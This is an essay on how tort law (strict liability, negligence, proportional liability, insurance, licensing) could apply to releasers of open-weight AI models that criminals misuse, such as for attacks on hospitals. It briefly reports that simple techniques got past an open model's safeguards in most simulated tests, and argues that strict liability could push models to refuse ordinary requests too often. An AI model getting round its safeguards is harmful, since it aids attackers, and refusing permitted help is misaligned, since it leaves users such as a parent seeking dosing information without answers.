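Suppose A expects criminals to do $5 million worth of damage if it keeps the weights and serves the model itself, and $15 million worth if it publishes them. A is strictly liable for whatever damage the victims can trace to its model. If A serves the model, its logs let victims trace 80 per cent of the damage, so A expects to pay $4 million. If A publishes the weights, there are no logs and victims can trace only 10 per cent, so A expects to pay $1.5 million. Publishing therefore cuts A's expected liability by more than half, even though it triples the expected damage.

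Negligence has the same problem, but Ramakrishnan thinks it also provides a way to offset it. A jury can treat the choice of a riskier release as evidence of carelessness, whereas under strict liability, how A releases the weights doesn't affect whether A is liable. This offset helps only if the victim can get the case to a jury.

Under negligence, the hospital must also show that B's carelessness caused its loss. If B carelessly skipped a safety test, the hospital must show that running the test would have prevented the loss, perhaps because B would have seen the results and withheld the weights. If B would have published the same file anyway, skipping the test did not cause the loss. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this is a reason to prefer strict liability, under which the hospital would have to connect its loss only to the model, not to a particular mistake.

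American courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of good claims. In one case that Ramakrishnan discusses, a federal judge reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, where plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness, judges might dismiss more cases where causation is doubtful.

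The best-known exception involves DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market.

A court could similarly divide liability among releasers by their share of downloads. If the attack required a model of a certain ability, and three such models accounted for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all downloads, their releasers would pay $3 million, $1.5 million and $500,000 of a $5 million loss. This method would be much less fair to releasers than it was to drug companies. One company's DES was much like another's, so a larger share of the market meant a larger share of the harm. Models differ in what they can do and in how easily people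 can remove their safeguards, so the most popular one may be used mainly by schools while criminals prefer the third. Download counts also miss private copies.

### California's vetoed bill and later laws

California came close to regulating misuse of this kind in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The words "materially enabling" would have extended this duty to harm that somebody else committed with the model.

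The bill would also have kept a developer responsible for versions of its model that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even if they had removed its safeguards. It would have required the developer to take reasonable care to make critical harms traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible. These duties did not depend on profit, so a charity with enough money to train such a model would have had to meet them too.

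SB 1047 would have done little for the hospital in this case, because the loss was far below $500 million and only the state's attorney general could have enforced the developer's safety duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

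The state laws that followed are mainly about disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish their precautions against dangerous misuse, as Ramakrishnan notes, but neither gives victims a new right to damages. California's main disclosure duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would exclude B. The revenue threshold serves to identify companies that can afford the paperwork, and a company above it has to comply even if the model in question loses money.

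These disclosures could still help the hospital in an ordinary negligence claim. If A had written that criminals might use its model to attack hospitals, it could not easily call the attack unforeseeable. If it had promised tests it never ran, the broken promise would be evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts often treat violating a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

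A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would give victims a federal claim against developers, while some policy writers want to limit developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who meet a high standard of care. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims over what users do with their models, so the hospital could sue only the criminal, who has disappeared.

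Ball lists monitoring for illegal requests among the safeguards a good system might encourage. In a footnote, he acknowledges that developers of open models often can't monitor use and that users can remove other safeguards. He writes that the solution is unclear. A certifying body would have to decide whether a company that has given up control of its model can meet the standard. If it certified A, the hospital would lose its claim against a company that could have paid, even though A's release of the weights had left it unable to detect the attack.

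## What each rule leads releasers to do

Developers certified under Ball's plan would know before publishing a model that they could not be made to pay damages for its users' crimes. This would affect their decisions, because liability rules influence what people do beforehand as well as who pays afterwards. A releaser must decide whether to publish the weights at all and how much to spend on safeguards first.

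Economists compare liability rules by their effect on such decisions. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, Shavell adds up the benefits people get from their activities, then subtracts the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing them. On this measure, a release is worth making if its total benefits exceed those losses and costs. The measure ignores who gains and who loses, so a rule can do well on it and still leave the hospital with its loss.

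### Costs and benefits to outsiders

Drivers can prevent accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Under negligence, courts check how carefully people drive but seldom ask whether a trip was worth making. Strict liability also gives drivers a reason to skip trips that are not worth the risk, because they must pay for every injury they cause.

Discouraging an activity is a mistake, however, if outsiders gain more from it than they lose. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how far people expose each other to similar risks, which resembles Fletcher's principle. It also depends on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on outsiders.

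*Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect* (Hylton, 2024) sets out the theory in more detail. Most activities, such as driving, harm and benefit outsiders roughly equally, so society has no reason to discourage them and a negligence rule is enough. Blasting harms outsiders far more than it benefits them, so the law makes blasters strictly liable, which reduces the amount of blasting. If a dangerous activity also brings outsiders large benefits, courts return to negligence. Courts treat rescuers even more leniently. In 1871 a New York court held that injured rescuers lose their claim only if they were reckless about their own safety, not merely careless. Hylton regards this as a kind of subsidy for saving lives.

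The law on dangerous animals gives the theory some support. Keepers are normally strictly liable, but Hylton finds that courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to zoos, wildlife parks, dogs that control predators, and cattle in prairie states. These animals are still hard to control, but Hylton thinks courts relax the rule because keeping them benefits the neighbourhood or because the neighbours impose similar risks on one another.

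*Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the case about uses of land that benefit the community, is less convincing evidence. Somebody had maliciously caused a fourth-floor bathroom to overflow, and the water damaged books in a storeroom two floors below. Hylton thinks the court refused to impose strict liability because supplying water is so useful. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, offers a simpler reason: an ordinary bathroom isn't very dangerous. If he is right, the case does not help a releaser whose model is both very useful and very dangerous.

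Hylton's theory compares kinds of activity rather than individual acts, so the result depends heavily on how broadly a court describes what the releaser did, as it does with common usage.

Hylton's comparison does not include the defendant's profit. *The Domain of Torts* is closer to the profit theory. It argues that the liability rules that apply depend on the type of benefit the injurer was seeking, and it distinguishes purely private benefits from public ones. The two approaches could give different answers for company A, which publishes its model to win customers but gives outsiders the same file as charitable institute B does.

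### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan applies Hylton's argument to AI. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer is unlikely to be paid for all the good it does. If the developer must still pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would make people better off overall.

Lord Justice Bramwell would answer that a business should close if it cannot cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that liability also affects many smaller decisions. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, and a parent with a feverish child may get no help. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was wrong to let the model answer. Strict liability might also lead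 a developer to sell chatbots only to businesses, because members of the public with mental health problems are more likely to come to harm.

A release can help protect against the same kind of attack that it makes easier. The hospital's engineers might use B's model to find and repair flaws before a criminal exploits them. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many models can carry out serious attacks, publishing another could help defenders more than attackers, though he calls the balance an open question. Under negligence, a court can consider this benefit, but strict liability would make B pay for the attacks its model assisted without giving B credit for the attacks the model prevented.

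### Subsidies for useful releases

Some supporters of strict liability agree that external benefits matter but would reward them separately. Shavell would keep strict liability because it encourages precautions that courts cannot easily check. Under negligence, a driver may text because nobody is likely to prove it, but under strict liability the driver pays for the accident anyway. Strict liability also makes people do less of a dangerous activity when it is not worth its full cost. Shavell would therefore abolish the American rule that exempts common activities from strict liability. Releasers would then lose one of their better defences as open models spread.

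Shavell then considers external benefits, using the example of a blasting firm. Each job does $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the firm should face a net cost of $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability alone and, if careful, nothing under negligence. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces the right figure.

Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced models with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger. In a 2024 essay that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. But a tax credit would do little for B or for C, the doctoral student, if they owe little or no tax, so they would need a grant or a prize.

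In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A grant could ease that problem for C, but only if C received the money before having to pay for insurance or damages.

Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate the right subsidy, which he thinks would be difficult even for cars and harder for models that people use in unpredictable ways. He also argues that a general subsidy would not correct a developer's smaller decisions. Suppose a government pays A $10 million to offer a model, and users ask the model for code that a few criminals could misuse but almost everyone else needs for honest work. A receives the $10 million whether or not the model provides the code, but pays damages only if it does, so A still has a reason to make the model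 refuse.

To change that decision, the government would have to pay A for providing this kind of code in these circumstances. It would need a separate payment for each of the many other useful abilities that carry some risk. Ramakrishnan thinks that no legislature is likely to enact such a scheme and that officials would need great expertise to run it.

His argument is strongest for closed models, whose developers can keep adjusting what the model will answer. B makes most of its decisions once, before it publishes the weights. The most important is whether to publish, and a single grant could influence that. But B also has to decide which abilities to remove from the model, and a single grant would not help it choose well.

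Ramakrishnan also considers paying developers after they lose a lawsuit. This would in effect be a public compensation scheme for people injured by AI, and he thinks it would be wasteful to make those people sue a developer before they could claim.

### A release in numbers

Suppose B is deciding whether to publish a model and could afford any damages a court might award. All figures are in millions of dollars. The release is worth 2 to B, because it advances B's mission and improves its reputation, and it is worth 60 to other people. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 10. Safeguards that cost 1 would reduce it to 4.

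If B publishes with safeguards, society gains 57, which is the combined benefit of 62 minus the cost of 1 and the harm of 4. Without safeguards, society gains only 52. Releasing with safeguards is therefore the best outcome.

Strict liability prevents that outcome. If B publishes with safeguards, it gains 2, spends 1 and expects to pay damages of 4, so it loses 3. Without safeguards it loses 8. B does better by keeping the model private, and society misses out on 57.

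Negligence gives a better result if courts require the safeguards. B spends 1 on them, owes no damages, and keeps a gain of 1. If it skipped them, it would owe at least 6 for the additional harm they would have prevented, more than the release is worth to it. B therefore publishes with safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so B could often learn in advance which safeguards it needed.

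If the law gave non-profit bodies complete immunity, B would gain 2 by publishing without safeguards and 1 by publishing with them. So it would publish without them, and society would be 5 worse off than under a negligence rule.

Suppose the release is worth only 1 to other people, perhaps because several free models already do the same useful work, and everything else stays the same. Even with safeguards, the benefits are 3 and the costs are 5, so society loses 2. Without safeguards it loses 7, so B should not publish either way.

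Strict liability now produces the right result, because B would still lose 3 by publishing. Negligence produces it only if courts also ask whether B should have published the model. If they look only at the safeguards, B still gains 1 and publishes. If they hold that publishing was careless in itself, B expects to pay damages of 4 and keeps the model private.

| Rule | Result for society if others gain 60 | Result for society if others gain 1 |
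|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0, no release | 0, no release |
| Negligence, judging only the safeguards | +57, release with safeguards | −2, release with safeguards |
| Negligence, also judging the decision to publish | +57, release with safeguards | 0, no release |
| Immunity for non-profits | +52, release without safeguards | −7, release without safeguards |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to others' gain | +57, release with safeguards | 0, no release |

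B receives none of the value that others get from the model, so strict liability, immunity and a negligence rule limited to safeguards each lead B to the same decision whether that value is 60 or 1. To get both cases right, someone other than B has to consider what the release is worth to outsiders. This could be a court deciding whether B should have published or an official setting a subsidy.

A negligence rule also leaves victims with expected losses of 4 while other people gain 60. A public fund could compensate the victims at an expected cost of 4. Under strict liability, B would compensate them itself, but it would need a subsidy of just over 3 to persuade it to publish. The two arrangements cost taxpayers similar amounts, so that cost is a weak reason to prefer either.

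### Can a court judge the decision to publish?

Weil argues in a 2026 manuscript that negligence law handles the second case poorly. As Ramakrishnan summarizes the argument, courts ask which precautions the defendant should have taken, not whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity. If no known precaution would have prevented the harm, the victim has no negligence claim.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes reason this way. Suppose a lorry driver takes a longer route to the shops for the scenery and hits a pedestrian despite driving carefully. Few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the extra danger. But he thinks social norms, which tolerate the driver's detour, do not permit someone to release an AI model that may cause serious harm just because the harm would be hard to predict or prevent.

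Courts have sometimes said that doing an activity at all can be careless, however well people do it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

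These cases show that a court could hold B liable for deciding to publish. They are less helpful when the harm and the benefits are close. A drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, whereas whether B's release is worth making depends on whether other people gain more than 3. A court might easily mistake a benefit of 2 for one of 4.

An official setting a subsidy could make the same mistake, and would have to assess every release in advance, while a court would assess only the few that led to lawsuits. But the court would be at a disadvantage because it would hear the case after the attack, when the hospital's loss was obvious and the benefits were spread among thousands of users who were not in the courtroom.

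Even occasional court errors could deter a releaser that receives only a small part of a model's value. In the first case, B gains only 1 under negligence from releasing with safeguards. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a court will wrongly find B careless and order it to pay for the harm of 4, its expected damages are 1.2, so B keeps the model private and society again misses out on 57. Legal fees could deter B even if the chance of error were lower.

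Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should often dismiss doubtful claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty in such cases. Choi's proposal to hold volunteers liable only for gross negligence would also reduce the risk of mistakes. But if skipping the safeguards counts as ordinary rather than gross negligence, B would not be liable and would save 1 by leaving them out, and the expected harm would rise from 4 to 10.

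### Unpaid benefits and lack of profit

Suppose A is deciding whether to publish the same file. The release is worth 20 to A because of its cloud services, and 42 to other people. The total benefit is still 62, so society still gains 57 from a release with safeguards. Under strict liability, A spends 1 on safeguards, expects to pay 4 in damages and is left with 15, so it publishes the model, although the same rule stops B from doing so.

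Strict liability is more likely to stop a releaser that makes no profit from doing something worthwhile, because such a releaser often leaves most of a model's value to others. This is a better argument for treating B leniently than the claim that people who gain nothing should not have to pay. But B earns no money in either case in the table, and its release does more harm than good in the second, so lack of profit alone is not enough to tell the cases apart. A would have an equally good claim to leniency if its cloud business failed and left it with a benefit of 2 while others gained 60.

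A legislature might still prefer a rule based on non-profit status, because a court can check a charity's registration much more easily than it can estimate what a model is worth to strangers. But a company could then avoid liability by having a non-profit publish its model. Suppose companies are strictly liable and foundations are immune. A keeps 15 if it publishes the model itself, but 20 if a friendly foundation publishes it without safeguards. A would spend up to 5 to set up the foundation, and the expected harm would rise from 4 to 10.

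If foundations were liable for negligence instead, A would pay for the safeguards and keep 19. The expected harm would stay at 4, but A would still gain 4 by using the foundation. Applying the same rule to everyone would remove that advantage. Otherwise, courts would have to determine whether there was a commercial motive behind the foundation, which is difficult.

All these calculations assume that B and C respond to money the way a business does. Ramakrishnan notes that the assumption of rational self-interest fits sophisticated commercial firms best. C may expect to lose money and still publish the model out of a belief that all research should be public. Damages would then compensate victims if C could pay, but the threat of damages would do little to prevent the harm.

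Concern for others could also lead B to make better decisions than the example predicts. If B valued each dollar that users gained at ten cents, their gain of 60 would be worth 6 to B, and it would gain 3 by releasing with safeguards even under strict liability. If B valued each dollar of victims' losses at twenty cents, it would install the safeguards even if it were immune from liability, because preventing harm of 6 would be worth 1.2 to B and the safeguards cost only 1.

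It would be risky to rely on the threat of liability to make releasers careful. People who devote their careers to open models may find the benefits easier to imagine than the harm, and they hear from grateful users far more often than from victims. A requirement to test a model before publishing it may influence them more than the possibility of a lawsuit years later.

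## Releases that could enable catastrophes

In the three cases, the hospital's loss was small enough that A, the company, could pay it and B, the charitable institute, might be able to insure against it. Suppose instead that the criminal uses the same file to shut down hospitals, banks and power stations across a country, causing $10 billion in damage.

If B has $20 million, it can pay the victims a fifth of a cent for every dollar they lost, so a family owed $500,000 would receive $1,000. The victims would all need money at the same time. Another criminal could also repeat the attack the following year, because nobody can recall the released weights.

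A catastrophe could also happen without a criminal. Tse and colleagues point out that when a large share of applications are built on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can make many of those applications fail together.

Courts usually work out what reasonable care requires over a series of accidents. That is too slow when the first accident may be the catastrophe the law should prevent.

### How far behind open models are

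On 3 December 2026 the most capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

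The gap seems to be wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry (October 2026) for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 171 for the best closed models, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

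The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a similar gap in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In one test, models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model less than seven months older, at a little over half the cost. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could get into a well-protected hospital.

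Criminals already use open models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialize in October, when a large number of new software flaws were disclosed. He also thinks the heavy workload of emergency security teams looks like a sign that the system is working. None of this amounts to a catastrophe, but it makes one easier to imagine than it was a year ago.

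The evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns what models can do rather than what people have done with them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These tests do not show that an amateur with a model could make a weapon. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

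Developers may have a better precaution against biological misuse than against hacking. Casper and colleagues report experiments in which removing dangerous material from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is less clear whether such filtering would work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

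### Gains that are too small to pay for the damage

Suppose A earns $300 million from the cloud services it sells around its model, and an attack with that model does $10 billion of damage. A rule that capped liability at A's gain would cover 3 per cent of the damage and leave victims to bear the rest. If gain triggered liability but did not cap it, A would owe the full $10 billion but might not be able to pay it.

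C, the doctoral student, is a worse problem for the profit theory. If C strips the safeguards from a capable model and uploads the result, C may help an attacker more than A did. This may be the most dangerous release of all, yet the narrow version of the theory exempts it because C earns nothing.

Lord Justice Bramwell thought a machine should be suppressed if its earnings could not pay for the damage it did. A's release fails that test if the catastrophe happens. But if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $10 million, which A can easily afford to set aside. Profit is therefore more useful for funding a reserve before a disaster than for deciding who is liable afterward.

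### How much danger the release added

The risk-creation theory covers C as well as A, but a court applying it has to estimate the marginal risk of the release.

If existing models and tools make the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack 2.0 per cent, and B's release raises it to 2.3 per cent, the release adds 0.3 percentage points, or about 13 per cent of the total risk. If an attack then happens and nobody can tell which model the criminal used, there is roughly a 13 per cent chance that it would not have happened without B's release.

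In an ordinary civil case, the victims must prove that B's release was more likely than not a cause of the attack. At a probability of 13 per cent they would lose, and so would the victims of every later attack. They could win on these statistics only if the release more than doubled the risk.

This rule works especially badly when there are many releasers. If ten institutes each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, it rises from 2.0 to 5.0 per cent. Their releases together then account for 60 per cent of the risk, but each institute accounts for only 6 per cent, so none of them owes anything.

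Under proportional liability, each releaser pays for its share of the risk. B would owe 13 per cent of $10 billion, or about $1.3 billion, if an attack happened. Its expected payment would be about $30 million a year, equal to the expected harm it added. A releaser whose model was no better than those already available would owe almost nothing.

In the English case *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords applied a similar rule to asbestos. Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers later developed a cancer. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament changed the law for that cancer so that a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible employer.

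The change mattered because some of the employers had gone out of business. Under proportional liability the victim loses an insolvent employer's share, while under full liability the remaining employers have to cover it. If Parliament's rule applied to model weights, A might have to pay for the danger C had added. That would protect victims but be hard on a company whose release had added very little danger.

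Proportional liability also depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. If B's release raised the yearly chance to 2.1 per cent, its share would be about 5 per cent and it would owe roughly $480 million. If the release raised the chance to 2.6 per cent, B would owe about $2.3 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much, since they would be estimating the frequency of an event that may never have happened.

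### "Others would have released it"

B may argue that keeping its model private would not have made the world any safer. This is a good defence if equally capable weights, with safeguards that were equally easy to remove, were already public. In that case B added little risk, even if the criminal used B's weights. The defence is weaker if the equally capable models were closed, because their developers can monitor users and close accounts.

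Often, though, the argument is only a prediction that somebody else would soon have published a similar model. Such predictions can be right. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within 18 months. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities had arrived.

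Even an accurate prediction is only a partial excuse. If a competitor would have published an equally dangerous model 93 days later, B brought the danger forward by 93 days. In the earlier example, B's release added $30 million of expected harm in a year, so over 93 days it would add about $7.6 million. Defenders would also lose 93 days in which they could have repaired their systems.

If developers could escape all liability by predicting that others would release similar weights anyway, each could point to the others and nobody would be liable. American courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have held a person who carelessly started one of the fires liable.

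A court could reasonably consider weights that were public on the day of the release and ignore any that somebody might have published later. Most of the liability would then fall on whoever published a dangerous capability first. Developers would have a reason to wait, which would give defenders more time.

### Open models in the hands of defenders

People who protect computer systems can use the same models that criminals use. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that its open model found 2,436 security flaws in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Once engineers repair a flaw, attackers can't use it, whatever model they have.

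Open weights have particular advantages for this work. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders who adapt open models to their own systems can keep details of their networks private, respond faster and depend less on a few closed providers. AISI also notes that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model once people have their own copies.

Security professionals have long shared tools for similar reasons. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2024 statement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that most such professionals think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway.

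This argument concerns the size of the danger itself, unlike an appeal to the release's other external benefits. Suppose criminals' use of B's model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.3 percentage points, but defenders' use lowers it by 0.4, so that the chance falls from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent. B has made the country safer overall, and under proportional liability it should owe nothing, even if an attack that succeeds uses its model.

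The benefit may not reach everyone, however. A large hospital with a security team becomes safer, while a small clinic that rarely updates its software faces better-equipped criminals and gets little protection. George Fletcher thinks benefits to others do not reduce a victim's rights, so he would presumably let the clinic claim compensation for the added danger.

Defenders can also get much of the benefit without an open release. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything comparable. They also report that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open model, 64 to 100 per cent of the time but did not work against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, though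 they accept that the open model helps defenders too.

The advantage of an open release is therefore that it helps defenders whom a company would not have chosen. This help could be substantial, because most clinics and small software projects would never be on a company's list of trusted partners.

A flaw also remains dangerous until users install the fix. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Defenses that work for software may not work for biology, because an engineer can repair a program overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes months at best. The defenders' case is strong for a hacking model only slightly better than those already public, but much weaker for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

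### When the releaser cannot pay

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell explained why this weakens the incentive to be careful as well as leaving victims without compensation.

If B has $20 million and its release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million. But B cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $20,000. A safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to $10 million to society, but B would spend no more than $20,000 on it if it considered only its own costs. B would also have little reason to buy insurance, since most of the cover would be for debts it could not have paid anyway.

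Negligence gives B somewhat more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a safeguard would reduce an attack's damage from $10 billion to $2 billion without making an attack less likely. Under strict liability, either amount would bankrupt B, so B gains nothing by installing the safeguard. Under negligence, installing it might free B from liability altogether, so B would spend up to $20,000 on it. But the safeguard prevents $8 million of expected harm, so even negligence gives B far too little reason to install an expensive one.

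Ramakrishnan gives the example of a richer developer with $5 billion, whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The costs and chances of catastrophe below come from that example, and the other two columns are calculated from them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
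| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 |

The comprehensive measures are best for society because they prevent 1,800 more in expected harm than the basic ones and cost only 190 more. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures because they are cheapest for it. If a negligence court requires the advanced measures, the developer chooses those instead, because it pays 50 for them and owes no damages.

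Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also provides a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, but his figures suggest otherwise for a developer that cares only about money. The comprehensive measures cost 200, while the basic ones cost 60, including the chance of losing the whole company. Negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem, but a developer will still ignore an expensive duty if bankruptcy limits the penalty for breaching it.

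He is more persuasive about what happens inside a company. Under a negligence rule, its lawyers can tell managers that better testing may save the company from ruin, but under strict liability they can't promise that careful conduct will make any difference in court.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster too large for it to pay for, he argues, courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Suppose criminals use a model to attack one power station and engineers stop them after $1 million of damage, but the attack could have spread across the country. The court would add a sum for the disaster that nearly happened.

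The amount of punitive damages needed depends on how often such near misses occur. If A has $5 billion, it could not pay half of a $10 billion loss. If the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm from that unpaid half is $5 million. If a near miss is ten times as likely as the disaster, punitive damages of $500 million, which A could afford, would make its expected payment cover that $5 million.

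B could not pay the punitive damages. It has $20 million, so almost all of a $10 billion loss is beyond its means, and the same calculation produces an award of $998 million. Punitive damages would give B the right incentive only if a near miss had about a 50% chance of happening. The remedy therefore works better against large companies than against small releasers, for whom the judgment-proof problem is most severe. Victims would also have to trace the near miss to B's model, which is hard with open weights.

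American courts would also have to change their approach. They normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety, but Weil would award them without such conduct. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An award of $500 million for $1 million of damage would be 500 times the compensation.

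Ramakrishnan identifies another danger in relying on large damages. A developer that tests its model and records a serious risk creates evidence that future claimants could use, including to support punitive damages, so it may prefer not to look for such risks. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so a rule that penalizes them for knowing about risks could make a catastrophe more likely.

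### Compulsory insurance and licences

If releasers will not buy insurance voluntarily, the law could require it before publication. Suppose B must carry cover of $500 million. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the insurer expects to pay $500,000. A safeguard that halves that chance reduces B's own expected loss by only $10,000 but the insurer's by $250,000, so the insurer has a reason to ask for safeguards that B would not have bought for itself. It can pass some of the saving on to B as a lower premium.

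Insurers might be hard to find. Car insurers rely on most customers not crashing on the same day, while one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a premium from. And most policies last a year, while published weights may circulate for decades. B could upload the file and then stop paying, so the law would have to require a single premium that covered many years.

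Insurance of $500 million would still pay for only a twentieth of the damage. If the law required insurance for all of it, the premium would be at least $10 million, half of what B owns. That would stop most charities from publishing, including those whose models would do more good than harm. The requirement would therefore have to apply only to models that were found dangerous in a test, and somebody would have to run that test.

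Unlike liability, a licensing requirement works even if the releaser has no money, because an official can prevent the danger by refusing permission to publish. Tse and colleagues argue that open models need more cautious thresholds than closed ones, since developers lose most of their other controls after release. Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access, with open publication only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They note that there is currently no common standard, so one company can do minimal testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

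Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but also thinks that liability alone is inadequate. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before release, that developers are investigating and reducing their models' risks. That would make it harder for a developer to escape liability by not learning about the risks.

A licensing official could delay a model's release rather than ban it permanently, letting defenders use it first and allowing general publication once they had repaired the most serious flaws. The main weakness of licensing is that it binds only people within a country's jurisdiction. The most capable open models come from China, and an American refusal to license one would not remove the file from the internet or stop C from altering it at home. Officials might also reject useful models because the public would blame them for an attack but would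 never hear about the benefits of a model they had refused.

### Universities with nuclear reactors

The US Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 aimed to guarantee compensation after an accident without making it impossible for companies to build reactors. The operator of a large power reactor must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If the damages from an accident exceed that insurance, every operator contributes to a common fund. In 2024, the insurance and the fund together would have covered about $16 billion.

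Universities that run small reactors for teaching could not afford such payments. 42 U.S.C. § 2210(k) therefore exempts non-profit educational institutions from the duty to carry insurance. The federal government instead agrees to cover their liability above $250,000 for each incident, up to $500 million. If a university were liable for $40 million of damage from an accident at its reactor, it would pay $250,000 and taxpayers would pay the other $39.75 million.

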